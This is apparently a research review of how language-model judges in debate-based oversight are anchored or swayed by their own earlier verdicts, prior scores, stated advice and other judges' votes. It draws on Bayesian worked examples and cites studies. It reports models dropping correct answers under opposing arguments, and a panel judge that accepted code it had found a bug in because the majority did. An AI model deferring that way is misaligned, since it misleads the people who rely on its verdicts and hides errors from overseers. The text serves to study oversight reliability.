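This calculation applies an average ratio to a single case, but the ratio cannot be the same in every case. For example, if the adviser were 90% accurate, confidence should fall from 0.8 to about 0.31, and a drop 2.6 times as large would take it below zero.

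The switching rates give a more direct test. Under Bayes' rule, a model should abandon its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, which is when the odds that its answer is right fall below 1. Using 10,000 questions per condition, the researchers found the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when its answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched half the time at |
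|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model in the worked example, with 0.8 confidence and a 70% accurate adviser, is well inside the range where Gemma usually switched. The top row is stranger, because Gemma dropped most answers in which its confidence was below 0.77 even when the adviser was only 50% accurate. That is random chance on a two-option question, as Gemma was told in the prompt.

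Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user says, fully explains these results, though they suspect that training on human ratings made the models too deferential. They expect a sycophantic model to overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and these models did not. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why a model would be less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer.

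The results also differ from confirmation bias, in which people give extra weight to evidence for what they already believe. With its answer hidden, Gemma gave agreeing advice only slightly too much weight. With the answer visible, its confidence was usually already above 0.9, too high for the effect of agreeing advice to show, so the researchers could not rule out confirmation bias in that case.

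### Neither design is neutral

Showing a debate judge its earlier verdict risks entrenching that verdict, and hiding it risks making the judge give in to opposing arguments. Hiding it is clearly better when the judge has received no new information, since Gemma's confidence then stayed where it should, but hiding it was much worse after opposing advice. Choosing the design with the smaller average error doesn't avoid the problem, because which design that is depends on how much of what the judge reads goes against its first answer. Even a committed judge can give in, as GPT-4o did.

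Equally strong arguments for the two sides of a debate should cancel, but with Gemma's ratios they would lower the judge's confidence in its first answer. Suppose the judge starts with 0.8 confidence in that answer and hears from two advisers, each 70% accurate. The first agrees with it and the second disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence rises to 0.90 and returns to 0.80. If its confidence instead rises 1.1 times as much as Bayes' rule implies after the agreement and falls 2.6 times as much after the disagreement, it goes up to 0.91 and then down to about 0.67.

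Kumaran and colleagues gave only one piece of advice per question, so they did not test this prediction, which also relies on the same average ratios as before. But it suggests that a judge that can't see its earlier verdict might drift towards even odds during a balanced debate, which an experimenter could mistake for open-mindedness.

### From one line of advice to an argued case

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with written arguments instead of bare advice. Each model answered a multiple-choice exam question. If the answer was right, the researchers showed the model an argument for a wrong option in the same session and asked again. They made no claim about the reliability of the argument's author and added no remark such as "I think you're wrong".

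Llama-3.1-8B changed 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%, and Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable model, changed 17.5%. Every change was a corruption, because the test included only questions the model had first answered correctly. The percentages are raw rates, with no baseline subtracted.

One-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of answers on average, and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%. Two small Qwen models were exceptions, changing their answers about 10 percentage points more often when the arguments were longer. The small average difference makes Kumaran and colleagues' one-line advice look less artificial than it otherwise might, although even a one-sentence argument contains a reason and their advice contained none.

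Nikeghbal and colleagues also had models challenge one another. The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in the results, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%. If debates work the same way, capitulation depends far more on the judge than on the debaters, and a result for Gemma is weak evidence about any other judge.

The model's belief about who wrote a text also affected its answers in this experiment. It gave up its correct answer more often when told that it had written the opposing argument itself in an earlier session, by 7.1 points on average and 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Believing a text was its own made the model more likely to abandon its first answer here, but more likely to keep it in Kumaran and colleagues' study.

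Nobody argues for the right answer in these tests, whereas a debate judge reads both sides. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that this makes a difference. Models accepted an opposing response more often when a user raised it as a rebuttal to the model's own answer than when the model was asked to judge the same two responses side by side.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Kumaran and colleagues, even though the models yielded more after committing to an answer, because Kim and Khashabi changed two things at once. The rebuttal followed the model's own answer, and it also came from a user in a later turn. Kumaran and colleagues delivered the advice in a later turn whether the answer was visible or not, so their comparison isolates the effect of showing the answer. A blind judge is closer to Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition and will probably switch less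 often than a model that meets the rebuttal in a later turn.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also provides evidence that models can follow Bayes' rule fairly well when someone is trying to persuade them. It reports a moderate correlation between the beliefs of large models and those the rule predicts, although all the models deviated from the rule even when instructed to follow it. The correlation also doesn't rule out heavy overreaction, because updates that were all 2.6 times too large would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

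### Do newer models still do this?

The models in Kumaran and colleagues' study are now old, and the closest checks from 2026 changed both the models and the method. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used 78 moral dilemmas and a scale from 1 to 7 instead of factual questions. They recorded each model's preferred position, then presented the dilemma again with a false note that the model had previously chosen a different one. They counted how often the model then gave the position in the note more probability than its original one.

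GPT-4o did so 90% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 80% and Qwen-2.5 100%. When the researchers described the same positions as something "some people" found reasonable, the rates were 29%, 36% and 47%. In the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer, the false memory worked much less often:

- GPT-5.4: 12%
- Phi-4: 18%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19%
- GPT-5.4-mini: 20%
- Qwen-3.7-Max: 42%

The drop is large, but its cause is uncertain. Wang and Koch point out that the newer models in their sample are also the more capable ones. They also group the models inconsistently, counting Phi-4 among the newer models here and among the older or smaller ones in another experiment.

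The effect depends on the word "your". Without it, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 80.6% to 13.3% on a subset of the dilemmas, which fits with Gemma being unaffected by an answer credited to another model. None of the wordings had much effect on GPT-5.4.

A planted answer is less likely than a real one to reveal the bias, because it conflicts with what the model would otherwise say. Gemma also rejected most of the false answers in the even-number task, yet it stuck to its own answers on the latitude questions. GPT-5.4 may similarly notice when a planted answer is not one it would give, but still trust its own answers too much. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the newest judges are free of choice-supportive bias.

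Another of Wang and Koch's experiments is closer to a debate in which the judge has already committed to an answer. They reminded the model of its real first answer and gave it an argument for a different one. In a small version with 17 factual questions, which the models could already answer with some confidence, Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the opposing answer at all, but it may simply have known the facts. To detect entrenchment, they would have needed to repeat the questions with the first answer hidden.

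There is stronger evidence that a model's confidence in an answer rises when the answer appears to be its own, though this evidence comes from older models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, placing the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn, and the increase was significant for every model. They tested all four options for each question, so most of the proposed answers were wrong. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, so the study extends the finding to more developers but not to a new generation of models.

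*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that the size of the bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and with how much of the earlier context the model kept, and that the bias may be weaker in larger models.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked for the cause inside 22 models with up to 72 billion parameters. He put a "yes" or "no" in the model's own turn after a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. The two versions differed by one token, so any difference in the second reply must come from the earlier answer. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer shifted the second, usually in the same direction.

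Armstrong then compared the models' internal states after "yes" and after "no". Within each model, a large component of the difference was the same across topics. When he removed that component during processing, at most 17% of the effect remained. An experimenter with access to a judge's internals might therefore leave its earlier verdict in the transcript and still suppress most of the verdict's influence. However, in two of the models, the removal also changed how they answered questions asked on their own.

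Each of Armstrong's models carried its earlier answer forward in this way, but not all of them used it alike. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the sign of the effect in the parts that read the earlier answer. The instructions given to a debate judge could matter as much, so two experiments that both show the judge its prior verdict may not be testing the same thing if their instructions differ.

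## Earlier scores and other judges' votes in the judge's context

A judge may also see others' verdicts, such as a score from an earlier check or the votes of other judges on a panel. These verdicts will not necessarily anchor it. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma stuck to its own answer when that answer was visible, but not when the prompt credited the same answer to another model. Moving towards another judge's verdict can also be good reasoning, because that judge may have information this one lacks. How far a judge should move depends on how accurate the other judge is and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

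### A score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied models that grade texts rather than debates. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. There were five texts each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, all of which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. Each model judged each text in three conditions:

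- with only the task, the text and the scoring guide
- with an added note that the text was a revision
- with the note, an attempt number and a "prior score"

The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it revealed nothing about the text. They kept it below 4 because, in their intended workflow, a text that passes does not come back for revision. They did not tell the judges that the score was random. Each model judged each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 calls.

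The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

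The fall in the average score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though barely so for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The changes in acceptance for the two larger Llama models were within the margin of error. The size of Claude's average shift is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.139 to −0.245, because 20 texts are a small sample no matter how many times a model judges them.

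Acceptance is closer than scoring to what a debate judge does, since it is a choice between two outcomes. The acceptance rate does not simply follow the average score. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell about a quarter as far as DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell further than DeepSeek-R1's, presumably because more of its scores were close to 4.

A text that already scores near 5 has little room to go up, so random changes could look like a downward effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked for this in the 60 combinations of model and text whose average score without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score still fell with metadata in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.227. The effect was weakest for code review, at −0.047, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of text.

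### Does the size of the score matter?

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the UN. Their estimates were 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. If a prior score worked the same way, a prior score of 1 should lower a judge's score more than a prior score of 3.9.

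Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how a prior score in the context affects GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing. They measured the probability of each digit at the point where the model writes its score. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 0.926. When the metadata included a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, "4" had a probability of almost 1 in every case. They call this response threshold-like because adding the metadata had a large effect, but changing the prior score had almost none.

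The pattern does not always hold, and the measure can miss smaller effects because the digit before the decimal point would stay the same if the score drifted from 4.5 to 4.2. When the same model scored a summary, its scores did depend on the prior score, rising by 0.267 for each extra point, so a prior score of 3.9 would lead to a score about 0.77 higher than a prior score of 1.0. Among three Llama models, only the smallest showed a partial version of the threshold pattern, and the other two hardly reacted to the metadata.

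A threshold-like response would make sense if the judge took the metadata as evidence that someone had rejected the text, since every score below 4 indicates that equally well. The judge would then have some reason to lower its own score. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the judge moving its score towards the prior score itself, because the judges never saw a prior score above 4.

Comparing the second and third conditions does not isolate the effect of the earlier score either, because the third condition also adds the attempt number and changes the layout of the metadata. On the piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with all the metadata. Some or all of the drop from 4.80 to 4.36 could come from reading that this was, say, the fourth attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating the causes would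 require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in it.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers tried two extra instructions with GPT-4.1 on the summary. One told the judge to ignore prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The other told it to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score.

| Instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Drop |
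|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.245 | 3.817 | 0.429 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | 0.457 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | 0.633 |

Neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step made the drop smaller. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the judge still scored the text lower whenever the metadata was present. Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest drop, but only because it raised the score without metadata and hardly changed the score with it.

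The warning worked better in a test with labels instead of scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 judged these again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors when the classifier's wrong labels were hidden, and 25, or 48% fewer, when it could see them. With the labels hidden, it still gave the same wrong label as the classifier to 146 items, so the two models shared most of these mistakes before either could have influenced the other. With the labels visible, that number rose to 181.

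The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly. Without the wrong label, GPT-4.1 answered 167 of the items correctly (76.3%). With it, 17 of those 167 answers (10.18%) changed to the wrong label, and accuracy fell to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was attached, although 7 of 163 correct answers still changed to it. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 correct answers changed to the wrong label.

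Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the classifier's 222 errors when the label was visible (22.5%) than when it was hidden (29.7%). Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt where possible, and testing any warning on the model and task it is meant for. In a debate experiment, scores left in the context from an earlier round of judging could make a supposedly blind judge behave like a committed one, even if a different model gave the scores.

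### Seven judges see one another's votes

Conformity is the tendency to adopt the majority's view. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) traces research on it to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people gave up correct judgments under social pressure. Psychologists distinguish people who treat the majority's answer as evidence from people who go along with it to fit in, but a judge's final vote looks the same in both cases.

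In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether each of 600 programs was correct. They first voted alone. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, anonymized and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and voted again. Shu calls these rounds debate, but the judges had no sides to defend and argued with one another instead of listening to separate debaters.

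The main results cover the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of these when they voted alone, on 95.2% after one exchange and on 99.3% after three. The majority was right on 91.8% of the programs before the exchanges and 92.4% after them, a difference of two programs.

More importantly, the judges stopped disagreeing on the programs the majority got wrong. When they voted alone, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed on 16 of them. After three exchanges, the majority was wrong on 22 programs and every one of those verdicts was unanimous, so a person deciding which verdicts to check could not have found any of the errors by looking for split votes.

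Shu looked at 323 programs with readable verdicts in the first two votes. Leaving out ties, 260 of the 270 changed votes (96.3%) went towards the majority of the other six judges. One judge had found a bug but then accepted the program, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

The 96.3% figure alone does not prove conformity. If most judges get an easy program right and one makes a mistake, that judge will move towards the majority when it corrects the mistake, whether or not it has seen the other votes. Shu therefore repeated the second vote under other conditions. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

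| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Made-up verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

Asking the judges to look again, without any information about the other judges, produced about four fifths of the increase in unanimity. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their votes in all four conditions. Seeing real verdicts seems to have affected the direction of some changes more than the number of changes. The reasons added only 4.3 percentage points.

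The made-up verdicts test whether judges follow a majority even when its verdicts carry no information about the program. Each verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", regardless of the program, to match how often the judges voted "correct" in the first vote. Shu reports that 89.5% of the changed votes went towards the made-up majority and concludes that the judges followed the noise.

That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. With an 82% chance for each label, the majority of six labels will be "correct" about 99% of the time, excluding ties. The 89.5% is therefore almost the same as the share of votes that changed to "correct". Judges that became more lenient on a second look would produce a similar figure even if the labels had no effect on them. Labels with an equal chance of being "correct" or "incorrect" would have made a better test.

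Other comparisons in the table are better evidence that the votes influenced the judges. Compared with a second look alone, showing judges real verdicts without reasons raised unanimity by about 6 points, and showing them made-up verdicts lowered it by about 5. Both effects are much smaller than the jump from 39.5% to 95.2%.

The judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their votes. On the programs Shu used to compare them, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its votes after seeing the real opinions, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The judges ranked in almost the same order when the opinions were made up. This fits Nikeghbal and colleagues' finding that yielding to an argument depends mostly on the model that receives it.

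The results apply mainly to easier programs. Shu dropped a program as soon as one judge's reply was unreadable, and the dropped programs were often disputed ones. The judges had split four to three on 31.1% of the 277 programs dropped in the first exchange, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 cases. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one exchange. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%.

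### Panels that judge a debate

Carro and colleagues tested conformity among judges of a debate. Each judge read the debate and answered alone, then deliberated with the rest of the panel for three rounds. Panels had three or seven members, and the researchers instructed some members to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one. Either group could be larger, always by one judge.

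In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, while majority judges did so 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. None of the panel protocols asked the judges again without showing them the other judges' arguments, so some of the 25.1% may come from the second look itself, an effect that Shu found.

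Some conformity would be reasonable if the judges had reached their views independently. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of Statement 1, and two others, each right 70% of the time, choose Statement 2. If their mistakes are independent, the odds on Statement 1 fall from 7/3 to 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7, a probability of 0.30, and the judge should switch. If the other two always make the same mistakes, their votes count as one, and the probability falls only to 0.50. In Carro and colleagues' panels, the majority was as large as it was mainly because of the instructions, so it was poor evidence about the question.

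Minority judges changed their answers even when those answers were correct. The table shows how often they did so for each belief the researchers had given them.

| Panel | True belief, gave up the right answer | False belief, adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
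| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The diverse panels used five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave the judges different demographic profiles. In these panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch sides if it was wrong than if it was right. The reversal was statistically significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three. Among copies of Claude, the wrong side may have been more persuasive, or the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly.

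Deliberation raised the accuracy of the seven-member diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among seven copies of Claude, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. The scores are low because half of the panels had a majority with a false belief. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the demographic profiles together, so they cannot tell which helped. The judges in the diverse panels were also the least likely to adopt the false beliefs they were given, so they may have had more correct knowledge to share.

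Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels of three copies of the same judge model, partly because Carro and colleagues counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels did not agree, and only 24 went from a correct majority to a result scored as wrong. Many of those 24 may therefore have deadlocked rather than agreed on the wrong answer. Deadlock is the more likely explanation because majority judges rarely switched.

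Deliberation did not make human judges more accurate either. In rooms where they discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

### Collecting votes and circulating them

A panel can combine its members' knowledge without letting them see one another's answers. Carro and colleagues collected the votes of three copies of Claude after the debate and took the majority, which was right 53.8% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 55.3%. Neither improved significantly on the same panels' votes before the debate, but both were significantly better than the 44.0% for consensus.

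The human results were stronger. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Separate votes still aren't fully independent, because models often make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

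effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth n independent judges when r is 0 and only one when r is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the paper's estimate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about 2.2. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any protocol.

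Showing judges each other's votes adds another source of correlation between them. If a judge changes its vote because five others disagree, the count goes from 5–1 to 6–0, although nobody has learned anything new about the question. Treating the unanimous vote as six separate opinions then counts the same evidence more than once.

Losing the split votes also makes errors harder to fix. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and used the result to replace one judge's vote, trying each of the seven judges in turn. A single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. Before the judges saw one another's opinions, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the majority verdict, all correcting an error, but after one exchange no replacement changed it. The numbers are small, and the 8 corrections involved only two programs, but they disappeared because almost no close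 votes were left.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared separate voting with discussion by measuring how often a judge's preference between two answers was inconsistent when the answers swapped places. On their easier questions, combining the separate votes of three weaker models gave an inconsistency rate of 11.6%, compared with 13.3% for the best of the three alone. When copies of a small Qwen model discussed the answers instead, the rate rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. On harder questions, discussion lowered a larger Qwen model's rate from 64.9% to 51.8%. The comparison favors separate voting, but the voting panel contained different models while the discussion used copies of one, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

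Experimenters can use both approaches by having each judge vote in a separate call before the panel shares votes and deliberates. This preserves the original split as a guide to which verdicts need checking. It matters most for diverse panels, since deliberation improved their accuracy but may still have hidden useful disagreement.

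## Judges who report their confidence after each round

A judge who rates the two answers after every round states a verdict several times, and each rating could anchor the next. In the main experiment of this kind, by Michael and colleagues, human judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read.

The judge took the first turn, and then both debaters wrote opening statements. The judge and the debaters continued to alternate until the judge decided to stop. On each turn, the judge gave its probabilities for the two answers and could write up to 750 characters, for example to ask for a quotation. The debaters could read both the probabilities and the text.

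The judge's screen showed the transcript on one side and, on the other, every quotation so far in the order in which it appears in the story. A bar chart showed the score the judge would get with its current probabilities if either answer turned out to be correct. The judge then ended the debate or accepted a small penalty for another round. The scoring rule was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best score is 0. A judge who reports 50% and stops at once gets −1. Before any penalty, a judge who reports 99% confidence in an answer gets −0.01 if the answer is right and −6.6 if it is wrong. The rule is strictly proper, which means judges maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe. The researchers ranked the judges on a leaderboard by average score but paid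 them by the hour.

Only the final probability affects the judge's score, but the debaters see each rating and respond to it. A judge who leans strongly towards one side could report 50% to make both sides keep producing evidence, and the scoring rule would not penalize this. Ratings given during the debate may therefore be meant partly to influence the debaters. Michael and colleagues overlook this when they argue that judges have no reason to misreport their beliefs earlier in the debate.

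### One question, judged twice

Michael and colleagues published several transcripts chosen as instructive. Two of them concern the same question about the story "The Cool War": why did Pashkov, a Russian spy, sell small arms to the Cubans? The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the judge's confidence in the correct answer started at 50% and fell to 30% after the opening statements, when the judge wrongly said that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms. In the next round, the debater pointed out that it had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The judge acknowledged the mistake and moved to 60%. The debater then showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99%.

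If the judge had stopped after the first round, it would have chosen the wrong answer because of a misreading. Reporting its doubts let the honest debater correct the mistake, although the written comment probably helped more than the number. The judge did not anchor on its 30% rating, but it had held that rating for only one round and had based it on a reason that was easy to disprove.

In the consultancy, a single expert defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge gave twelve ratings, nine of which were 50%. It moved to 70% for the wrong answer after the fifth round, returned to 50% after the sixth, and ended at 60% for the wrong answer while noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence. Its score was about −1.87, compared with −0.16 for the judge of the debate. Neither judge shows signs of entrenchment. The consultancy judge seems to have mostly stayed at 50% because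 it lacked the information it needed to move.

### Accuracy and calibration

The full experiment had 19 participants, mostly students with competitive debating experience, who served as both debaters and judges. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and as the consultant, with human judges.

| Condition | Sessions | Right answers | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
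| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 after controlling for who was judging). Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

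The calibration error measures how far the judges' final confidence was from their accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers grouped the verdicts by confidence into bands ten percentage points wide, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. Judges of human debates were the best calibrated, but only 88% of those who finished at 95% confidence or more were right.

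Judges were good at choosing the answer, but their overconfidence lowered their scores. Only in human debate did they do better on average than the −1 they could have had by reporting 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds, at most 0.20 for four rounds, does not fully explain the low scores. Without it, judges in human consultancy would still have averaged −1.04 at best, while the same answers with a constant 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83. In human debate, judges averaged −0.76 at best before the penalty, while a constant 84% would have averaged −0.63.

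Michael and colleagues also checked calibration using the ratings from every round. Judges were overconfident above 90% in all four conditions. Below 90%, they were overconfident in human consultancy but underconfident in human debate, where answers they rated at, say, 70% were right more often than that. The underconfidence could come from anchoring on the opening 50%, since a judge who adjusts too little from there will report probabilities too close to 50%. Ordinary caution would have the same effect, however, and anchoring would not explain the overconfidence above 90%.

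### Stopping too soon

A quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debate came from judges who stopped after one round. Another 8% came from judges who stopped immediately after changing their preferred answer, which left the debaters no chance to respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both cases.

This advice is based on few debates. Judges got about 25 human debates wrong, and the two kinds of mistake account for about eight of them. The researchers give no matching figures for the debates that judges got right. If judges stopped after one round just as often in those debates, stopping early would not be a sign of error.

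However, an overconfident judge is likely to stop too early because it sees little to gain from continuing. Suppose a judge reports 99% when its real chance of being right is 88%. By its own estimate, its expected score is −0.08, so further debate can gain it at most 0.08, and the penalty for the next round alone is 0.05. If it knew its chance was 88%, its expected score would be −0.53, leaving much more to gain. The researchers set the penalty low enough that a judge at 90% should continue even if another round would raise its confidence by only two percentage points. They suspect that judges stopped earlier than this because another round also took time and effort.

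Letting the judge end the debate also makes the average confidence after each round easy to misread. The main results don't include this average. Judges tend to stop when they are confident, so the debates that reach a fourth round are mostly the ones that were difficult to judge. Average confidence could therefore fall from one round to the next even if every judge became steadily more confident.

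Every judge in the experiment gave ratings, so we cannot tell how the ratings affected the verdicts. The comparison between debate and consultancy is still fair in this respect, because judges gave ratings in both. In early pilots, the researchers tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided when to stop. These debates were more confusing and often ended too early. But the final design introduced ratings, comments and the judge's power to end the debate at the same time, so its advantages over the pilots may have nothing to do with the ratings.

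### Why rating each argument can favor the last speaker

Psychologists have studied what repeated ratings do to people's judgments. In the belief-adjustment model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, a person who rates a claim after each piece of evidence uses the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it. For the kind of task in which each item counts for or against a claim, the adjustments are:

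after a supporting argument: new belief = old belief + b × (1 − old belief)

after an opposing argument: new belief = old belief − a × old belief

Beliefs and the numbers a and b all lie between 0 and 1. Both a and b reflect the strength of the argument and the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence. A supporting argument moves the current belief part of the way to 1, and an opposing argument moves it part of the way to 0.

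Suppose a judge's confidence starts at 0.5 and both arguments have a strength of one half. The supporting argument closes half the gap to 1, raising confidence to 0.75. The opposing argument then removes half of that, leaving 0.375. If the opposing argument comes first, confidence falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625.

| Order of the arguments | Start | After the first | After the second | Bayes' rule, after both |
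|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The side that speaks last wins in both cases, even though the arguments are equally strong. Under Bayes' rule, arguments with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3 would cancel and leave the judge at 0.5.

Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, attribute this to a contrast or surprise effect, in which negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and positive information raises it less. Hogarth and Einhorn's model differs most from Bayes' rule when the judge is nearly certain. At 0.5, the opposing argument in the example lowers the belief by 0.25 under both. At 0.9, it lowers the belief by 0.45 in the model but by only 0.15 under Bayes' rule.

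The next table shows how this affects the judge's prior verdict. It continues the example for three rounds, with the supporting argument first in each, for one judge who starts undecided and another who starts at 0.9.

| Belief before the debate | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0.336 |
| 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.369 | 0.342 |

The two judges end with nearly the same belief. Under Bayes' rule they would have ended where they started, at 0.50 and 0.90, because the arguments cancel out. A judge who updates like this is anchored at every step, but its prior verdict has almost no effect on its final belief. If the arguments were weaker and each closed only a tenth of the gap, about half of the initial difference between the judges would remain after three rounds.

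Repeated ratings could therefore lead to capitulation rather than entrenchment. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite effect in language models, a choice-supportive bias in which models were more likely to keep an earlier answer if they could see it. It is not known whether the belief-adjustment model, which describes people, also describes a language model that rates each speech.

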